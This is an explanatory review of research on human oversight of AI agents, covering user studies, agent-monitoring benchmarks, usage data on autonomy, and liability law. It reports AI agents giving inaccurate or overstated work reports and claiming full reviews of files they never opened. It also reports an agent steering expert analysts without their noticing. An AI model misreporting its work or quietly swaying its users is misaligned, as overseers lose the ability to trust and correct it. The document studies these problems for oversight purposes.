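Before agents were common, most research on this question studied people making decisions with advice from an AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions.

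That is a demanding standard, and most studies of agents don't test it. Shao and colleagues found that people working with an agent produced a better result than the agent alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. They didn't measure what the same people could have done without the agent, and He and colleagues didn't include a group working without an agent either.

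In CowPilot's evaluation with GPT-4o, the agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, people alone completed 89%, and the two together completed 95%. But there were only 27 tasks, so the six-point gain over people alone amounts to fewer than two tasks, and the people were three of the paper's authors. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, people and the agent together completed 81%, less than people completed alone.

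On 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches and work with files, Magentic-UI succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, still well below the score of about 92% that people achieve. The simulated user was a language model that had a person's written solution plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. The gain therefore shows the value of good information more than the value of passing control between agent and user.

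Success rates also don't measure the effort that joint work saves. With GPT-4o, CowPilot's users carried out an average of 1.1 steps per task, compared with 9.9 when they worked alone. Someone might accept a slightly lower success rate to save that effort. But the users still had to watch the agent's other steps in case they needed to object, so joint work reduced their clicking more than it reduced the attention they had to give.

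All of these evaluations used models from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern in the 106 experiments holds for agents, help from people will become less useful on tasks where agents outperform them, and may start to lower the success rate. A person who corrects a capable agent's calculations could then make them worse, but would still know better than the agent which shuttle they need to catch.

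## Can people tell whether the finished work is right?

When an agent stops, the user usually sees a summary and a log of its actions, often with screenshots and links to sources. Even if all of these are accurate, they may not reveal an error in the work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of studies in which an agent worked out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. The trace for such a task may correctly show the agent looking up prices and comparing totals, without making it obvious that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. A screenshot may show a real price that applies only on one day. The family can't tell from a link to the official price list that the agent assumed they live outside Washington State. The summary gives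 a single figure for the savings.

Coding agents' reports have the same problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for was still missing.

Yang's team compared 435 agent reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim went beyond the records or contradicted them. The team also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. So a user who confirms that the agent ran the tests may still accept a false conclusion. The sessions came from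 public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the rates may differ inside companies. Users do notice some false reports, which made up 10.3% of the failures Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit.

An agent's report can also fail to mention work the agent skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates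 don't apply to ordinary tasks.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

Each of Grunde-McLaughlin's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the previous section. The first study used the same three tasks as the earlier trial of that agent, and probably the same participants.

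Among the finished attempts, one of nine pizza orders had the wrong items, five of ten lists of tuna recipes were wrong, and ten of twelve answers for the aquarium savings were wrong. Participants could step in at any time, so these are joint failures of person and agent. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed an assumption about where the family lived, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

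Some people saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Others found the trace too long and repetitive to review.

The second study therefore tested three shorter formats, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with citations, in which key phrases linked to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. They took about 525 seconds per task with the list and about 390 with each of the other formats. Each percentage comes from only about two dozen judgements, and each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may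 explain some of the gap.

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard interface | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
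|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An effect size compares the difference between two averages with how much individual results vary. People who recognised a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, and Hedges' g reduces this slightly to correct for the small sample. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

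With only 12 participants, the study's estimates are imprecise. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not save time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out an effect on accuracy. Of the three results, only the increase in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new design didn't help them catch more errors in this sample. Its slightly higher accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard interface. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Few people would do that for an everyday task.

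The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers still ticked that requirement, as an automated version of the interface might. The user then saw a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

People in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". People caught errors least often with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process.

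When people review an agent's process, they can spot a missing step more easily than a badly executed one. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But an agent can look up the prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of annual passes, as a careful person would, and still use the wrong youth price. Hiding the process wouldn't solve this, because people also struggled when a format showed them too little of it.

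Explanations can persuade people in a similar way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed five groups of 25 people AI answers to hard science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had little ability to check them. The table shows four of the groups, with acceptance of wrong answers calculated from the published accuracy figures.

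| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Seeing the model's reasoning mainly led people to accept more right answers. Seeing arguments on both sides also reduced acceptance of wrong answers by six percentage points, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning contained errors.

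Showing people quotes from a source seems safer than giving them an AI's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. People who saw the three most relevant passages judged about as accurately as those who had the whole article, and did so faster. People who saw an AI explanation were also quick, but they caught fewer errors. The explanations came from a model instructed to justify the answer, which is a harsh test of explanations. For complicated answers, the full article may still be the better choice.

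### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and wrote standing instructions before a task, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored agents closely, perhaps because the tasks they assigned were small and finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing results.

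Developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After asking the agent to fix something, they also had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

To cope, the developers used four shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan.** They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One read the plan and the result but added, "I don't care what it does in between."
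- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes, looking for anything odd.
- **Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One developer accepted the agent's use of a software library because they had never used it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, and nobody could read everything an agent produces, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. Reddit users often complain that agents depart from their plans, and when that happens, reading the plan reveals little about the finished work. Developers who defer to the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One person gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, which helps only if the agents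 tend to make different mistakes.

Some developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews don't show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Shortcuts would probably be riskier on longer tasks, since each quick check would have to cover more work.

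### Finding the choices worth checking

Skimming would be safer if software pointed people to the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to measure how well models can find such decisions in software work. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description. The model has to find important behaviour in the code that the description no longer mentions, such as how a scoring program treats unanswered questions.
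- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to each project's code that contradict its description but still pass the existing tests. One might count similar answers as correct when the description requires an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model has to identify the decision the user should check and cite the evidence.

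The researchers also created the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way to organise the evidence. Ordinary software groups each request in a session record with the actions that followed and the agent's response, and keeps links to the original entries. A model then reads this version instead of the raw record.

On the real sessions, eight models scored 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision from the raw record, and 0.28 to 0.52 with the graph. Every model also cited at least one correct piece of evidence in more sessions when it had the graph, with the range rising from 34–55% to 37–61%. The graph helps, but even the best models often miss what the user would have objected to.

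False alarms are another problem. In a separate test on real sessions, half of which contained nothing worth raising, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions it should have flagged and 84% of those it should not have. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If ten of every 100 sessions contained a decision worth checking, GLM-5.3 would flag about five of those ten and 14 of the other 90, while Luna would flag about nine and 76.

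Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a review process in Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex compared several versions of a program that classifies data. Without the review, it chose the best-scoring version, which got 90 of 120 cases right, against 86 for the original. With the review, Codex found that eight of the new version's extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user and kept the original. The researchers picked tasks with known problems and ran each once per condition, so the results don't show how reliable the method is. They also didn't test whether people make better decisions with this evidence.

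### Making checks cheaper

| Aid | What becomes easier to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the work meets conditions someone wrote down | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Independent record of actions | Whether the agent did what it reported | Whether it did the work well |
| Stated assumptions | Choices that depend on the user's circumstances | Assumptions missing from the list |
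| Reversible draft | The actual result, before it takes effect | Errors the user doesn't notice in the draft |

**Tests** are easy to repeat, which matters when every correction requires another review. But all 500 changes in SilentSwap passed the existing tests. Yang's team describes a plugin that passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, then hung when the user tried it. One developer Dhanorkar's team interviewed suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. That would work only if the tests covered everything the user wanted.

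**An independent record** comes from the harness, not the agent. The harness could show a line such as "opened 31 of 40 files" beside the agent's summary, so even a user without expertise could see that some files were never opened. But this line wouldn't show how carefully the agent read. Smyth and colleagues report that agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they looked inside every file.

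Software can also compare each claim in a report with the record, much as the consequence ledger does before an action. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the claims they had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims. Because they also labelled the claims themselves, the detector and the labels may share some mistakes.

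**Stated assumptions** let users check an agent's work against what they already know. A family can correct "you live outside Washington" in seconds, but might need minutes to find that assumption in a trace. Participants in the second and third studies valued the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Several wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the affected work. But a short list can mislead, and two participants worried that a list with few or no assumptions had left something out.

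**Reversible drafts** give people more time to catch an error but don't make it easier to see. The pizza task ended with a full basket, so a user could still remove the wrong items before paying. Participants in the first study also wanted to go back to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there. That would make errors easier to correct, as YoloFS does for files.

In the aquarium case, the agent only gave a number, so there is no draft to undo. The family's best check is probably to look up the youth price themselves before buying the passes.

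## How does supervision change with experience?

Most of the experiments described so far observed people for a single session. Someone who works with an agent every day for months might learn where it tends to go wrong, or might stop checking its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run by itself more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often.

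### What the usage records contain

Anthropic divided each session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The researchers measured how long turns lasted. They couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had a Claude model classify anything that required judgement, such as how complex a task was or why someone had interrupted.

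People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

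The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Because the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, so an agent left alone with such a task would fail half the time.

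Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, because the internal figures cover a whole workforce over a period when the models improved, and better models need less correction.

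Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the counts don't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

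### What the records leave open

The figures on automatic approval and interruptions cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the figures in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start, so part of the difference may come from who they are rather than from their experience.

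Users who approve each action can also object by refusing one, while those who approve everything automatically have to interrupt. In later figures from Anthropic, users refused 3% of approval requests. At that rate, if each turn contained four requests, users would refuse at least one in about 11% of turns, more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupted. People could therefore interrupt more while objecting less overall.

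Only some interruptions are corrections. In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to correct Claude or add technical context, and in 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, they already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Its product also steered newcomers towards approving each action by making that the default. Software is easier to test than most work, so the same pattern may not appear in law or medicine. Counts of interruptions also leave out mistakes that users never noticed.

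Claude Code's default has since changed to automatic review, so many newcomers now start without approving each action. They may miss a chance to learn what the agent tends to get wrong, though they lose little if approving each action mostly taught earlier users to click "yes".

### Supervision by exception or habituation

The records fit two accounts of how experience changes supervision. In one, users learn to let routine work run and save their attention for signs of trouble. In the other, users have seen so many harmless actions that they stop examining them, and they hand over more control because checking has become a chore.

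Both accounts predict more automatic approval, but they differ on other measures:

| Measure | Supervision by exception | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | At least as many as new users catch | Fewer than new users catch |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Late, or only when the agent is visibly stuck |
| Use of automatic approval | Mainly for work that is easy to test or undo | For risky and safe work alike |
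| Time spent on review | Longer when the work is complex or risky | Short whatever the work |

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of habituation, in which people stop paying attention altogether. But some interruptions may not reflect close attention, since even an inattentive user will notice an agent that has hung. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers supports habituation, but the rate fell within one session of answering approval requests, so it doesn't show how months of monitoring affect attention.

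A better test would be to plant harmless errors in the agent's work and follow the same people for months, randomly assigning some to approve each action and others to use automatic approval. As an easier first step, Anthropic could use data it already has to compare why users with different levels of experience interrupt the agent. If experienced users mostly interrupt to correct it, that would support the idea that they supervise by exception.

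Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, and thinks the test should be whether people can monitor the agent and intervene when it matters. This standard is sensible, but the February data show only that people intervene, not whether they do so at the right moments.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues expect long use to make people worse at oversight. Their argument has five steps:

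1. The agent does more of the work, so the person has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge.
2. The person's skills fade, and newcomers may never acquire them.
3. The person loses track of what the agent is doing and relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation.
4. The person catches fewer mistakes.
5. Developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If many approvals are careless, training favours confident, easily skimmed work, which people then check even less.

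The evidence they cite comes from quite different technologies:

| Claim | AI agents | Chatbots and AI advice | Other automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills fade | Users' own accounts | A review of research on students; brain recordings of people writing essays | An observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy |
| People lose awareness and take shortcuts | Interviews with developers; a workshop paper on software engineers | Studies of people who took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy | Experiments with expert systems and unmanned vehicles |
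| People catch fewer mistakes after long use | No direct test | Indirect evidence from studies of critical thinking | The colonoscopy study |
| Training on approvals makes oversight worse | No direct test | Studies in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them | None |

The evidence on agents is strongest for the shortcuts, which developers described in interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues. But interviews from one period can't show that the developers used to review code more carefully.

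People also seem to know less about work they have delegated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and that the program's developers say nobody has a complete mental model of it. But even before agents, one person seldom understood everything in a large software project. It matters more whether someone still understands each part well enough to notice when it is wrong.

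The evidence that skill fades is limited. The brain recordings showed less connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches an agent's mistakes. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it concerns experts whose job is to find abnormalities, but it was observational, so something other than the AI might have caused any decline.

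Doing a task is also different from checking it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day gets less practice at writing code but more at reading it. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", but most of their evidence is about people who use automation to do a job, and much less is about people who practise finding its errors. They describe no experiment that measured how many of an agent's mistakes the same people caught before and after months of use. The last step, in which careless approvals shape later agents, is a plausible warning, which they present as a potential loop.

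### A trial with expert analysts

An October 2026 trial shows that an agent can strongly influence experts, even in about an hour. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis use Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for that answer.

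The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An employer who read such justifications to find out who made the decisions would underestimate the agent's role.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that experience and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the effect. Deferring to the agent could still be sensible, because the report also says that serious flaws appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

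The trial supports the concern that people stop forming independent judgements, but it doesn't show that their skills had faded, because the effect appeared within a single task. It also doesn't show that they would accept wrong answers, since both options were defensible. A German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That makes the plan a weaker safeguard, but late registration is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

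### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Their best reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust, and cite a study in which training for better reasoning made models more likely to invent or misuse tools. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be hard, but they aren't evidence that people fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is at least consistent with some adaptation.

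Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary, but point out that people need attention and critical judgement to use them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found such misplaced trust in their experiment, where an improved trace made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers. A better interface also can't help a reviewer who lacks the expertise for the task or has been approving requests for hours.

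A third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that even a very good agent will face users whose needs conflict. They add that training on people's preferences can't fix oversight if people prefer agreeable, confident answers. This reply is strong against relying on user ratings alone but weaker against automatic review, which doesn't depend on a tired person's approval and already catches more of the clearly dangerous commands than people do.

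With fewer decisions left to them, though, people would be less tired but, like Bainbridge's operators, also less practised.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to build support for the overseer into both the product and the working day. Few of their proposals have been tested with agents:

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planned friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Mixed results with AI advice and AI-written plans |
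| Rotation and breaks | People switch tasks, or alternate between working with and without the agent | Older research on attention and automation |
| Training | People learn which errors to expect and how to tell when their attention is fading | No cited test with agents |
| Practice without the agent | People regularly do the underlying task themselves | No cited test with agents |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes and checks whether the reviewer finds them | Research on airport baggage screening |
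| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | No cited test with agents |

The trial with analysts is a reason not to expect too much from having people record their view first. When the agent argued against a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst was 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't test a formal requirement to write the view down, and such a requirement might make people hold to their view more firmly. If they still switched, the record would let someone else see that the agent had changed their mind.

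Practising without the agent uses up time that delegation was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for skills that people need to judge the agent's work or take over from it. A company might have its programmers fix some bugs by hand each month, but it would gain little by making employees book their own flights.

Planted errors measure detection directly and could also show whether experienced users have become habituated. The employer needs to plant enough of them, because a reviewer who catches only half of all errors has a 50% chance of catching a single planted error, but only about a 5% chance of catching at least eight out of ten. The errors must also be harmless if the reviewer misses them.

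Employers could instead look for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. If managers reward long reviews, for instance, a reviewer can leave the window open without reading. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping output targets that punish careful checking, because training is unlikely to help someone whose bonus depends on approving quickly.

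### Three months of oversight work

Reviewers may also stop caring about the work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent a three-month term checking a chat assistant that helped 159 students with exercises in a statistics course. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved. Reviewing these logs resembles reviewing an agent's traces, although the assistant wasn't an agent.

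The tutors could choose how and when they worked, and found the workload manageable. Their main complaints were that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and message students. The tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written. The tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight felt more competent at the task afterwards, and the eighth's rating didn't change.

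But the tutors still didn't know whether most of their feedback mattered, because they couldn't tell from a single revision. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but can't settle them, so someone in charge has to decide what counts as a mistake.

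The study was small, had no comparison group and gave the tutors only about three weeks with the new interface. It measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught, so it can't show whether more satisfying oversight is also more accurate. Some tutors liked the task because they learned from the assistant's answers, but this could make them judge those answers less independently.

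## Who is legally liable for what an agent does?

People who supervise an agent carefully still miss some of its mistakes, and someone has to bear the loss. The agent can't, because software isn't a legal person in American, Canadian, British or EU law. It can't own money, make a contract in its own name or be sued. Liability falls on the people and companies that build, supply or use it, and most disputes are about which of them pays.

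Agency law seems an obvious source of rules because it covers people who appoint someone else, such as a buyer or a broker, to act for them. The person who appoints the agent, called the principal, has to honour what the agent does with authority. That authority is actual if the principal gave it, and apparent if the principal's conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. For example, if a shop's buyer exceeds a private spending limit, a supplier who didn't know about the limit can usually hold the shop to the order.

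Agency law only partly fits AI agents. Unlike a human agent, software cannot agree to a job, owe the principal loyalty, or be made to compensate the principal for ignoring instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an AI agent authorised its conduct, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The supplier can also be a legal agent of its customers. A US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that its screening software acted for the employers who used it. On that theory, Workday could be directly liable as well as the employers.

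### Contracts that nobody has read

In the United States, the main rule on contracts made by software is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. Someone whose agent orders a printer cartridge therefore can't escape the contract just because no human saw the order.

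Section 14 doesn't settle what happens when the agent ignores its instructions. The official comments on the Act treat a program as a tool and make its user generally responsible for the results. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed rules, but they foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the Act's definition of an electronic agent.

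Under section 10 of the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 might qualify. The section doesn't mention a shopper whose own agent mistakenly orders 11, so that shopper would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the seller knew or should have known about the error.

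In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on contracts made by trading programs. A fault on a currency exchange had led the programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but the court held that the contracts were valid. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what the programmer had known when writing them. That approach suits a program with fixed rules better than an AI agent, whose developer can't list in advance what it might buy.

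### When a company's agent deals with the public

The principle that people are responsible for their tools helps customers when the tool belongs to a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about fares for travel after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this.

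Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an action. But a company would struggle to argue that it is less responsible for a booking its software made than for advice its software gave.

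California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer can argue that the employer removed the safeguards, but not that the agent acted on its own initiative.

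The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken the same position. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His statement isn't a rule, and the FTC has shown little interest in writing one. In January, its head of consumer protection said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC did propose a policy statement on AI in 2026, but it concerns state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs", not what agents buy or send.

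Ferguson has been more reluctant to hold toolmakers responsible for what their customers do. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. The FTC withdrew that order in December 2025. Together, these positions suggest that the FTC is more likely to pursue a shop whose agent misleads customers than the company that built the agent's model.

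In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's dealings with customers in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Since April 2025, the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

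Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to prevent harm and doesn't determine who pays for it. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

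Most everyday agents fall outside this rule. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, along with AI used as a safety component in certain products. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that orders office supplies would not.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, the date moves to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI but withdrew it in 2025, so most claims for compensation still depend on national law.

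### A wrong cartridge, $50 over budget

Suppose someone in the United States tells a shopping agent, "Buy a toner cartridge for my printer, for no more than $80." The agent has the user's card details and shop login. It buys a cartridge for $130, and the cartridge doesn't fit.

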